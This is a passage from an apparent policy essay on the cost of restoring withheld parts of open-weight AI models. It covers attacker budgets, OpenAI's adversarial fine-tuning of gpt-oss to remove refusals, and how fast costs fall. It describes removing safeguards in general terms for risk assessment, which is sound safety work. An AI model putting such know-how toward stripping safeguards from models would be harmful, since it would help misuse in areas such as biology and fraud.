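| Llama 2 70B, steered by 7B models | None | None | None for training | 88% of the average gap to the tuned 70B model | About 20% more computation in every use |
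| Chroma, from FLUX.1 schnell | 8.9 billion | 5 million pictures | About 105,000 (H100) | No comparison with FLUX.1 pro | Share spent on undoing the distillation |

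## The attacker budget assumed in release decisions

Retraining FLUX.1 schnell into Chroma took about $290,000 of computing. Even if Black Forest Labs had known that figure before it released schnell, it would still have had to guess who might pay it. Every claim that a withheld capability is safe depends on such a guess, because somebody with enough money, data and skill can rebuild any component, if necessary by training a whole new model. "Safe" therefore means safe from people who can spend less than some amount, which developers often don't state.

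Researchers have assumed very different attacker budgets. O'Brien and colleagues used about 34 H200 GPU-hours to attack their filtered models. OpenAI, in the study described below, assumed an adversary with at least $1 million to spend on GPU-hours, enough for about 365,000 on H100s at $2.74 each. A model that withstands the first attacker could easily fail against the second, who has more than 10,000 times as much computing.

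### What an attacker can spend

A restorer can buy most of what they need, and hardware is among the easier purchases, but the type matters. A gaming card should be enough to repair Chameleon's output head, so a person can do it at home without involving anyone else. Inverse-LLaVA needed more memory than gaming cards have, which means owning or renting data-centre chips, and a rental company can refuse a customer or keep records.

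Data can be harder to get than chips. Ordinary captioned pictures are free to download, but good training data on a hazardous subject is scarce, and assembling it may take the expertise that the attacker hoped to get from the model. A budget also has to include the attacker's assumed level of skill, although published code lets a beginner use an expert's methods.

Developers can easily underestimate how much time an attacker has. A developer's test may last two weeks, but nobody can recall weights once they are public, so an attacker can wait years for cheaper chips, a better method or a finished version released by someone else.

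The last part of the budget is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, so a single test can make it look weaker than it is. Attackers restore the withheld components on their own machines, where failed attempts use only time and computing and nobody else sees them.

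### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI described the attacker's budget in unusual detail before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the ability to collect harmful data, and a compute budget of, for example, "7 figures USD in GPU hours". They also assumed that this adversary could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

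That last assumption is less secure than it looks. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.8 million at $2.74 an hour. An adversary with a budget in the upper half of the seven-figure range could afford that run. The main obstacles would be expertise, data and the experiments not counted in the final training run. If the whole project took four times as much compute as the final run, that compute would cost about $23 million.

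OpenAI's researchers acted as the attacker, using the company's best internal training methods on the larger model. They first trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its other abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Their tests included questions about practical laboratory knowledge, procedures with errors to find, hacking competitions and simulated computer networks.

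The retrained model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

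The cybersecurity training hardly helped. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management, which more training on hacking did not fix.

Repeated tries helped more, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional hacking challenges. A well-resourced attacker might manage that in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention. The number of attempts therefore limits the use of some capabilities much more than it limits restoring them.

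The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them, and this conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. According to the model card, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model had not reached "High" in either area, even after the adversarial training.

This is good evidence about what a skilled team could do with the methods it tried, but weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with a seven-figure budget, because the paper doesn't give the GPU-hours that the team's own runs used. The team also says it may have fallen short of the maximum because its datasets were fairly small, its software tools were simple, and it didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data.

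The missing documents matter most here because they are the closest thing in gpt-oss to a withheld component. The team had indirect evidence that restoring them would achieve little. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology training data had not been reduced in the same way, did about as well on the biology tests once the team had removed its refusals too. But this comparison also suggests that the reduction hadn't removed much capability.

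The comparison with other open models, by contrast, probably overstates how much risk gpt-oss adds. The team gave only gpt-oss the adversarial training, and the other models would probably have scored higher with the same training. Still, the team warns against relying on such comparisons alone, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one goes only slightly beyond the last.

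### Guidance without a figure

Meta tests models in a similar way but doesn't publish a budget. For closed models, version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, from April 2026, covers adversaries who can only send requests. For open weights, it adds people who can change the model's behaviour by training it further, and Meta commits to training the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its capability.

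The framework distinguishes states from other actors and high skill from low skill. It lets evaluators consider monetary cost and access to compute, but gives no amount for either. Meta promises to report the time and resources that evaluators spent, so readers may at least learn the budget of the test.

The attacker's assumed budget matters more under version 2 of the framework, which changed the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The decision now depends explicitly on whether the mitigations would withstand the assumed attacker. The framework's example of an acceptable result is at least 80 per cent refusals or safe answers on a biological test, and at least 40 per cent under typical adversarial attacks. Such thresholds are of little use for open weights, because OpenAI's team used training to remove almost all refusals.

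According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the model reached "high risk" before mitigations and "moderate or lower" after them, so Meta released it in July. A month later, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta had promised to open the weights of the next version, 1.2. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without Meta's external filters, so an assessment of open weights has to be based on the risk that remains once an attacker has removed those filters.

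Most of the components in earlier sections fall outside Meta's framework, which covers catastrophic risks from models that are highly capable in dangerous subjects or that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. The larger Chameleon model took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fiftieth of that threshold. Voice cloning might fall under the framework's large-scale fraud scenario, which includes impersonation, but a model that generates mediocre images would not.

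*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, is more relevant because it also covers sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented. NIST took public comments on this second draft until March 2025.

In the draft, NIST asks developers to consider how many malicious actors exist, what they want, what they can do and what other tools they have. A common weakness of safety tests is that the testers may have less time or money than a real attacker. NIST says developers should then allow for the gap when they interpret the result, or make the testers' task easier, for instance by giving them more access to the model or dividing the task into parts. NIST also suggests a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk expected in the real world, partly because attackers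 keep learning after the release. The margin should be larger for more severe or less certain risks.

For chemical and biological misuse, the draft describes three non-state actors: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. It compares them by scientific experience, available time, access to materials and ability to use AI models, including by fine-tuning them. The profiles contain no dollar amounts, so a developer cannot determine from them whether the violent group could afford a $290,000 restoration.

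NIST also acknowledges that companies may not be able to simulate an attacker's resources accurately. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, but a rough figure would still let outsiders check the reasoning. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 survey of open-weight models, found "no commonly adopted standards" across developers and jurisdictions, so two companies can both call a release safe while assuming very different attackers.

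### Compute thresholds in law

Two legal texts do contain figures. They were meant to determine who is responsible for a modified model, and neither describes an attacker, but each implies how much later work on the model the original developer might be responsible for.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the responsible developer of a new model. Otherwise, the original developer's safety duties would have extended to the modified version.

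A modifier had to pass both of SB 1047's limits, $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so the implied attacker budget depends on the operations limit, which costs much more to reach. At 40 per cent of the H100's rated speed, that many operations take about 21 million GPU-hours, which would cost $57 million at $2.74 each. No adversary in the documents above has that much money. SB 1047 also would not have covered any partial release described so far, including Behemoth at its estimated 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

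The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, somebody who modifies such a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models presumed to pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

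The table applies the one-third test to earlier examples as if an outsider had done the work. The shares are approximate, and the first three compare GPU-hours instead of operations.

| Modification | Share of the original training compute | Over a third? |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing Chameleon's output head | 0.0005% | No |
| Training all of Chameleon 7B (Lumina-mGPT) | 0.6% | No |
| Adding image input to Llama 3.1 8B, at Meta's level of spending | 17% | No |
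| Enlarging Falcon3 from 7 to 10 billion parameters | 20% | No |
| Doubling Llama 2 13B and training it to match the 70B model | 300% | Yes |

Only recreating a model size that was withheld exceeds the assumed attacker budget. Restoring a dormant capability, which may be the most consequential change, falls well below it.

A fraction of the original compute would also make a poor attacker budget because it grows with the size of the model, while criminals' funds do not. A third of the training compute costs about $270,000 for Chameleon 7B and about $33 million for Behemoth.

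### Counting the capable actors

A simple model shows how an assumed budget turns into a number of people. An actor restores a capability only if they can afford to and think it worth the price:

N(C) = number of actors with B > C and V > C

C is the restoration cost, B is what an actor can spend, and V is what the restored capability is worth to that actor beyond the best substitute. For simplicity, C is the same for everyone, although in reality an expert would pay less than a beginner. All the figures in the next table are invented.

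| Group | Number of actors | Budget | Value without a substitute | Value with a good substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 10,000 | $2,000 | $300 | $20 |
| Criminal groups | 200 | $50,000 | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| States | 20 | $100 million | $1 million | $10,000 |

In this section, a hobbyist could spend $2,000 but wouldn't pay more than $300 for the capability. The criminal groups are limited by how much they can raise, which is less than the capability would earn them. The counts below use four costs from earlier sections: the $80 fine-tuning run, two weeks of an engineer's time, Chroma, and training Llama 2 13B until it matches the 70B model.

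| Restoration cost | Capable actors without a substitute | Capable actors with a good substitute |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 10,220 | 220 |
| $8,000 | 220 | 20 |
| $290,000 | 20 | 0 |
| $2 million | 0 | 0 |

In this example, a good substitute discourages all 10,000 hobbyists from the $80 restoration, as a hundredfold increase in its cost would. The substitute doesn't make anybody safer, because the hobbyists use it instead, but the restoration cost no longer matters to them.

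The count also leaves out copying. Suppose each capable actor has an independent 1 per cent chance of succeeding and then publishing the result. The probability of at least one public copy is then 89 per cent with 220 actors and 18 per cent with 20. Once a copy is public, everyone else need only download it, so all 10,220 actors have the capability.

Both probabilities are rough. The attempts are not fully independent, since an obstacle that stops one skilled team may stop them all, and states and criminals have good reasons to keep a restored model to themselves. The table also omits the people who have published restorations so far, who are mostly university groups, companies and independent developers with no hostile purpose. They restore models for research, reputation or the pleasure of having the model, and they routinely publish the results. Whether a malicious user can get a restored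 model may therefore depend on these groups' budgets rather than the user's own.

### A high budget or a moderate one

The main argument for assuming a high budget is that others can copy a rebuilt component. If one attacker rebuilds it and publishes the result, everyone has it, so the developer has to consider the richest person who might publish rather than the average attacker. Overestimating the budget is also easier to correct than underestimating it, because the developer can release a withheld component later but can't take back released weights.

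The argument for assuming a moderate budget is that rich actors have alternatives to rebuilding a withheld component. A state that wants cloned voices can hire engineers and train its own system, so withholding one encoder hardly affects it. Meta reasons this way in its tentative rules on AI-controlled drones, where it could assume that anyone with highly effective private control software also has the resources to build specialised models. A sensible actor won't pay more to restore a component than the cheapest alternative costs, so developers need not consider larger budgets. Without that limit, they would have to assume an attacker who can train the entire model, and withholding a component could never count as protection.

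The disagreement depends mostly on what the rich actor does after rebuilding a component. The moderate view is right about a state that keeps the component secret, since the state gains little that it couldn't have had anyway. But if the rich actor publishes the component, people who had no other way to get the capability gain it too, and the moderate view is wrong.

The budget a developer should assume also depends on the kind of harm. Fraud and sexual images do more damage as more people can produce them, so the relevant budget is that of the richest group likely to rebuild the component and publish it. Judging by Chroma, that is at least $290,000 for compute alone. A biological attack needs only one group, which may never publish anything, so there the developer should consider the richest malicious group that has no other way to get the capability. OpenAI's assumption of a seven-figure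 budget is reasonable for that case. Among the restorations priced in earlier sections, only those that make up for a large difference in model size cost more than $1 million in compute.

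## How fast restoration costs fall

A developer chooses an attacker budget before a release, but the weights stay public for years. The cost of rebuilding the missing part usually falls in that time, mainly because chips do more work per dollar, researchers find training methods that need less computation, people publish code and data that restorers can reuse, and AI agents have begun to do some of the engineering. The best record of the combined effect is the cost of rebuilding GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI partly withheld and that outsiders have rebuilt repeatedly since 2019.

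### The price of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest, 1.5-billion-parameter version over concerns about misuse such as mass-produced fake news. It released a 124-million-parameter version first, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November.

Outsiders had already rebuilt the full model by then. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students with no experience in language modelling did it in August. They adapted the published code of Grover, another large text generator, and kept most of its settings. OpenAI hadn't released its training text, so they collected web pages linked from popular Reddit posts, as OpenAI had done. They took only the tokenizer from the released smaller versions. Google provided the computing, which they valued at about $50,000. Their model predicted text about as well as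 GPT-2 on most datasets.

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has since cut the cost much further. In a note that Willison (2026) quotes, he puts the original cost of training GPT-2 at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors running for a week at $8 an hour each. In July 2024 he trained a model of the same size in 24 hours on eight H100s. This cost $672, at $28 an hour for all eight, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. The model matched GPT-2 on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible ending for a passage, but Karpathy cautioned that his evaluation was not comprehensive (Best of AI, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)*, 2024).

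Two lower prices from those years are for models other than the withheld one. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a $20 run that produced the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released from the start. *Want to build your own chatbot for $100?* (Goldman, 2025) covers the first release of nanochat, Karpathy's kit for training a small chatbot. The $100 version was weaker than GPT-2. Beating GPT-2 took about 12 hours at $24 an hour, or about $290, according to *nanochat* (Willison).

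Since January 2026, Karpathy's *nanochat* has included a leaderboard for the fastest run that beats GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, an average over 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The table's last column gives the average yearly factor by which the cost fell from the original $43,000.

| Date | Training run | Cost | What counted as matching GPT-2 | Yearly factor since February 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
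| February 2019 | OpenAI's original | $43,000 | | |
| August 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | $50,000 | Similar text prediction on most datasets | |
| July 2024 | Karpathy's reproduction | $672 | HellaSwag | 2.2 |
| October 2025 | nanochat, first release | $290 | "Slightly outperforms", no test named | 2.1 |
| January 2026 | nanochat, 3.04 hours | $73 | CORE | 2.5 |
| 4 March 2026 | nanochat, 2.02 hours | $48 | CORE | 2.6 |
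| 14 March 2026 | nanochat, 1.65 hours | $40 | CORE | 2.7 |

The time in the last row comes from RepoPilot, an automated summary of the project's files, and the price is based on the same $24 an hour. On interruptible machines, the 2.02-hour run would have cost about $15.

The model of 4 March scored 0.2571, only 0.0006 above GPT-2, and CORE scores are noisy, according to the copy of the project's documentation hosted by Mintlify. The times also leave out evaluation and logging. Neither point much changes the factor by which the cost falls each year, because over seven years a twofold error in the final price would move it only from 2.7 to about 2.4 or 3.0.

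### What brought the price down

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, offers a rough split of the 600-fold fall to $73 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026):

600 = 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data)

He calls this a quick sanity check and says he has no experience of training language models. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Hans Gundlach makes a similar calculation for the fall to $672 between 2019 and 2024. He attributes a factor of about 10 to hardware, a factor of 3 to better data and fewer repeated passes over it, and the remaining factor of about 2.25 to better use of the chips. He warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four.

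His hardware factor is probably too high because it uses 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, which is Nvidia's rating for a special mode that skips zeros. The ordinary 16-bit rating is half that, which lowers the hardware factor to about 5.5, close to Byrnes's 6. Better use of the chips would then account for a factor of about 4.

The record training time for nanochat fell by a factor of 1.84 in just over six weeks between January and March 2026. All the runs used eight H100s, so none of the gain came from hardware. The largest contribution, a factor of 1.37, came from switching to ClimbMix, a public Nvidia dataset that others can now use without repeating the work of assembling it. AI agents' changes to the code contributed a factor of 1.22, and lower-precision arithmetic and larger batches together contributed 1.10.

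A longer-running contest shows how much a latecomer gains from other people's published work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contributors compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed text-prediction loss on eight H100s as quickly as possible. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, classified all 77 records up to March, by which time training time had fallen from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. Techniques taken directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. One record cut the time by 30 per cent, mainly by adopting a newly released software tool.

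That speedup took 22 months, a rate of about a factor of 6.5 per year. But many of the techniques were older than the contest, and spreading the same gain over the seven years since GPT-2 gives a factor of only 1.6 per year. Someone who returns to an old release after several years can, like the early contestants, use all the accumulated improvements at once.

### Image generators trained from scratch

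The price of training an image generator fell faster at first. The first Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, took 150,000 A100 GPU-hours to train, according to its model card. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, put the cost at $600,000. In April 2023, the training company MosaicML reported training a comparable model, based on Stable Diffusion 2, for just under $50,000. In July 2024, Sehwag and colleagues, in *Stretching Each Dollar*, trained a 1.16-billion-parameter generator for $1,890. For most of the training, they hid three-quarters of each image's patches so that the network had far less to process. They reported a competitive FID.

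The cost fell from $600,000 to $1,890 in under two years, a factor of more than 300, or about 20 per year. Part of the drop came from lower rental prices and newer chips. Sehwag and colleagues used about 500 H100 GPU-hours, and an H100 does roughly the work of three A100s, so the amount of computing required fell by a factor of about 100, or 11 per year.

The lowest training costs have changed little since 2024. In early 2026, the photo-editing company Photoroom described a text-to-image model that it had trained in 24 hours on 32 H200s for about $1,500, only a fifth less than the 2024 price. Teams at this end of the market tend to set a budget and then train the best model they can within it, so later progress has probably improved image quality more than it has lowered costs.

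Unlike GPT-2, this series has no fixed quality to measure against. Generators built on released encoders allow a fairer comparison. In 2026, Singh and colleagues matched the FID of Zheng and colleagues' 2025 model with about a tenth of the training. But that was one improvement on one dataset of labelled photographs, so it is weak evidence of how fast costs fall each year for free-text generation.

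### Competing estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Published estimates differ by far more than their margins of error would suggest:

- Gundlach gets 1.6 times a year from the speedrun, with the data and model size held fixed, and about 2.2 with better data included.
- Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, found about 3 times a year. They compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text.
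- Epoch AI estimated about 6 times a year in December 2025, with a range from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.
- An estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in the same month gives 16 to 60 times a year for catch-up, meaning the computation that later developers need to reach a level that somebody else has already reached.

The definitions explain much of the spread. Someone catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, copy its published methods and choose data that suits the tests. These advantages can raise test scores sharply without making the model much better at predicting ordinary text. The speedrun excludes most of them by requiring every contestant to use the same data.

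The transformer, the design behind current language models, has a larger advantage over its predecessors in larger models. If developers adopt it once and then keep building larger models, a calculation like that of Ho and colleagues can count the growing advantage as continuing algorithmic progress. Byrnes thinks their figure is mostly an artefact of this kind. He doubts that learning algorithms have improved more than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and a correction to how developers balanced model size against data.

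*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes's essay, lists several techniques that Gundlach did not test in the earlier experiments Byrnes relies on. Byrnes already allows a further factor of about 2 for such omissions. The reply also argues that published models show a gain of more than tenfold on HellaSwag without using a stronger model's outputs. That is evidence for faster progress, but only on one test, and Gundlach warns that some newer training text may resemble HellaSwag's questions.

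None of the estimates measures restoration, and there are good reasons to expect its cost to fall at a different rate. The estimates concern whole language models, mostly trained from scratch, which can use the best current design, while someone who builds on released weights has to keep the old one. In the speedrun, Gundlach found that changes to the model's architecture contributed the most, and a person repairing Chameleon can't use those. Better data, faster chips and lower-precision arithmetic still help.

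Restoration costs can also fall suddenly. Gröger and colleagues replaced a training stage of about 30 GPU-hours with a projector they calculate in half a minute, a drop that could not have been predicted from a yearly average. The largest drop comes when somebody publishes the restored weights.

For a component that requires training a large model anew, the catch-up figures are the closest match, because the restorer is trying to reach a level that someone else has already reached. Those rates may still be too high for a restorer who has no stronger model to learn from. Applying any of these rates to a small part attached to a frozen backbone is a guess.

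### Years until a restoration becomes affordable

If the cost falls by the same factor g every year, a restoration that costs C today will cost C / gᵗ after t years. Setting that equal to B, the budget that the developer assumes an attacker has, and solving for t gives

t = ln(C / B) / ln(g)

If restoration costs $1 million and the budget is $10,000, C / B is 100 and ln(C / B) is 4.6. If the cost falls by a factor of 3 each year, ln(g) is 1.1, so the wait is 4.2 years. The table also includes Chroma, at $290,000.

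| Yearly factor g | Basis | $1 million to $10,000 | $290,000 to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Speedrun with fixed data | 9.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 2.7 | GPT-2 prices | 4.6 years | 3.4 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 years | 3.1 years |
| 6 | Epoch AI | 2.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 16 | MIRI, low | 1.7 years | 1.2 years |
| 60 | MIRI, high | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |

The GPT-2 row includes the effect of cheaper hardware, while the other rows count only computation. Converting those rows to dollars means multiplying g by the yearly improvement in computing per dollar, which has averaged about 1.3 according to an Epoch AI figure that Byrnes cites. That turns a factor of 3 into 3.9 and shortens the wait for the $1 million restoration from 4.2 years to 3.4. But H100 rents rose by 35 per cent in 2026, and if they rose that much every year, a factor of 3 would shrink to 2.2 and the wait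 would grow to 5.8 years.

An error in g usually matters more than an error in the cost estimate, C. When g is 3, doubling C delays affordability by about eight months, while raising g to 6 brings it forward by more than a year and a half. The $1 million restoration becomes affordable after 1.2 years at the fast end of Epoch AI's range and never does at the slow end.

The same formula gives the minimum a restoration must cost at release to stay beyond a $10,000 budget for three years. If the cost falls by a factor of g each year, that minimum is $10,000 × g³, which is $270,000 when g is 3, $2.2 million when g is 6 and $41 million when g is 16. Most of the restorations priced in earlier sections cost less than $270,000.

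### AI agents and the cost of skill

Labour is most of the cost of a cheap restoration, so a forecast based only on computing prices would leave out much of the possible change. If AI agents made an engineer four times as productive, the $8,000 assumed earlier for two weeks' work on Chameleon's output head would fall to $2,000. The same two weeks of work are a small share of the cost of restoring Chroma, so its total would fall by about 2 per cent.

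It is uncertain whether agents help that much. The factor of four is roughly what Anthropic's staff reported for their own work with Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, according to a July report on agents' spending by METR (2026). Anthropic also said that the model led its staff to merge eight times as many lines of code. But progress doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to the amount of code, and people judge their own productivity poorly. METR's own survey gave a factor of about two, and both organisations advise caution. When Anthropic asked 18 of its staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it, four said yes.

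METR tested agents directly on the speedrun. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,400. It then had agents work from the March record and looked for the budget at which paying a person would have achieved as much as running the agent. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the apparent gains were noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements and were better value than people, but only up to about $3,000. Beyond that, they ran out of new things to try sooner than people did. Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs, so a cheaper agent would not have saved much.

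Other experiments suggest the same mix of persistence and limited originality. Karpathy's agents found about 20 improvements to nanochat in two days and cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). In an experiment on a related contest, agents run by the AI company Prime Intellect cut training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. That 2 per cent gain took around 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, which would cost about $38,000 even at the lower H100 price. In a later comparison, Prime Intellect found that the models all produced similar ideas and differed mainly in how well they ran their experiments.

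A restorer with a published recipe needs competent engineering more than new ideas, so restoration should suit agents better than record-breaking does. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, gives some support to this. Agents did all the engineering on research questions from two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this would happen. Restorers can also judge their results more easily, because they can see whether a model produces recognisable pictures.

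*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) is the closest test of whether agents can follow a recipe. It gave agents the previous speedrun record and hints about the next improvement, but they struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints. Newer models would probably do better, given METR's results.

Agents can also find faults that people overlook. METR describes an agent called Station that found the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Diagnosing Chameleon's output head required similar work. But Station's record, like the three others that credit an agent, also lists a human contributor, and nobody has disclosed how much that person did or how many attempts failed. There appears to be no published test in which an agent tried to restore a withheld component, with or without help from a novice.

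### Where costs may not fall

Cheaper computing doesn't supply missing data. Tong and colleagues' decoder drew text well only after they added millions of pictures of text, which a restorer could generate by computer. Somebody who wants to teach a filtered language model a hazardous laboratory skill can't generate the missing data without a source that already has the knowledge. Testing the results may also require a laboratory. In these cases the formula applies at most to the computing share of the cost, and the rest may not fall until another model with the knowledge becomes public.

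Some of the past savings also have limits. Byrnes points out that no chip can be more than 100 per cent busy and no parameter can take up less than one bit, so better use of the same hardware can't keep cutting costs forever. Low prices on data-centre chips also don't carry over to every machine. The model card for *nanochat d24 base champion* reports that one developer trained a nanochat model on a gaming card with 12 gigabytes of memory and reached about 59 per cent of GPT-2's CORE score. Another 133 GPU-hours of training produced a version that the developer decided not to use.

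The quality target may also move. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell a thousandfold because the target stayed at the same 2019 score. A restorer who wants to match a developer's current flagship faces a new and usually larger model each year, so the cost of matching the frontier can stay high or rise even as the cost of reaching every past level falls. If costs fall by a factor of 3 a year, the cost of training a model like Behemoth would drop from about $100 million to $1 million in 4.2 years, but the result would only match a model that was already behind the best in 2026. The value of that delay depends on the harm. It matters more for a programming assistant, which has little value to an attacker once it is outdated, than for a synthetic voice that can fool somebody's relatives today and will still fool them in four years.

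## Restoration cost as a criterion for release

A developer could decide about a partial release by a simple rule: publish the parts only if rebuilding the missing one costs more than an attacker can spend. But attackers don't have to rebuild anything if they can get the capability another way, and a cost that is high on release day may not stay high. A more precise version covers both points:

M(t) = the smallest of the costs C_r(q, t) over all routes r

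publish the parts only if M(t) > B for every t from 0 to H

C_r(q, t) is the cost of reaching quality q by route r, t years after the release. M(t) is the cost of the cheapest route at that time. B is the attacker's assumed budget, and H is the number of years the developer wants protection to last.

### The cheapest route

An attacker can restore the withheld component, use a substitute, train a comparable model from scratch or steal the original. The cost of training from scratch is the most an attacker would reasonably pay for a restoration. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing for the whole Llama 2 series would cost about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices.

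Theft is the hardest way of obtaining a withheld component to assign a cost to, because after a single leak everyone else can get the component for free. The risk of theft also grows if the developer shares the component with selected outsiders. Kapoor and colleagues cite the first LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023 with limits on who could use it, as evidence that such limits are hard to enforce.

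Suppose a company withholds the voice encoder of a speech model to prevent impersonation. It assumes that someone trying to rebuild the encoder could spend $50,000, and it wants the protection to last one year. These figures are invented.

| Route | Cost on release day | Cost after a competitor's release |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the encoder | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Train a comparable model from scratch | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
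| Steal the encoder | $2 million | $2 million |
| Use another cloning model | None available | $0 |
| Cheapest route | $400,000 | $0 |

Withholding the encoder easily meets the criterion on release day. If costs fall by a factor of 3 a year, rebuilding it will still cost about $133,000 at the end of the year. But three months after release, a competitor publishes a model that clones voices equally well, and the cheapest way to get that capability now costs nothing. This would be true even if the encoder were ten times harder to rebuild.

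Taken literally, the rule now forbids publishing the other parts as well, which makes little sense when anyone can download the competitor's model. The developer needs to compare two numbers:

M₀ = cheapest route if the developer publishes nothing

M₁ = the smaller of M₀ and the restoration cost

If M₀ is already below B, attackers can obtain the capability whatever the developer does, so publishing the parts adds little risk. Publishing is dangerous when M₀ is above B and the restoration cost is below it, because attackers can then use the published parts to obtain a capability they otherwise couldn't.

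The comparison works only if the substitute is equally good. A free model that produces only a vague resemblance doesn't replace one that can fool a relative, so the developer has to set q before looking at the alternatives.

### Reasons to use the criterion

A developer can test restoration cost before release, which is a practical advantage over most measures of risk. The developer can give the parts to a team that has never seen the missing component, set a budget, and compare what the team builds with the original. Outsiders usually can't make that comparison because they don't have the original.

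The same test can compare designs for withholding image output. A developer could overwrite the output head, leave image generation out of the backbone's training, or keep some layers on its own servers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) discusses the server option. In experiments on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct a small private portion, but researchers don't understand well how the cost changes with the size of the model or the share kept private.

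Another design separates selected capabilities into modules during pretraining so that the developer can leave them out later. Researchers have shown this only at small scale, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. If somebody tries it on a large model, a restoration test with a stated budget would be the natural way to find out whether the omitted modules are harder to restore than an overwritten head.

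Estimating the cost of restoration in dollars can also show that an omission or safeguard protects less than it seems to. Casper and colleagues observe that resistance to thousands of training steps may sound strong, yet an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run them. They list tokens, steps, compute and effort among the units used to measure resistance, with no common standard.

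Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines described a second case in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company had trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than existing open models. It doesn't say what the training cost, so readers can't tell which attackers could afford to do the same.

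### Objections and replies

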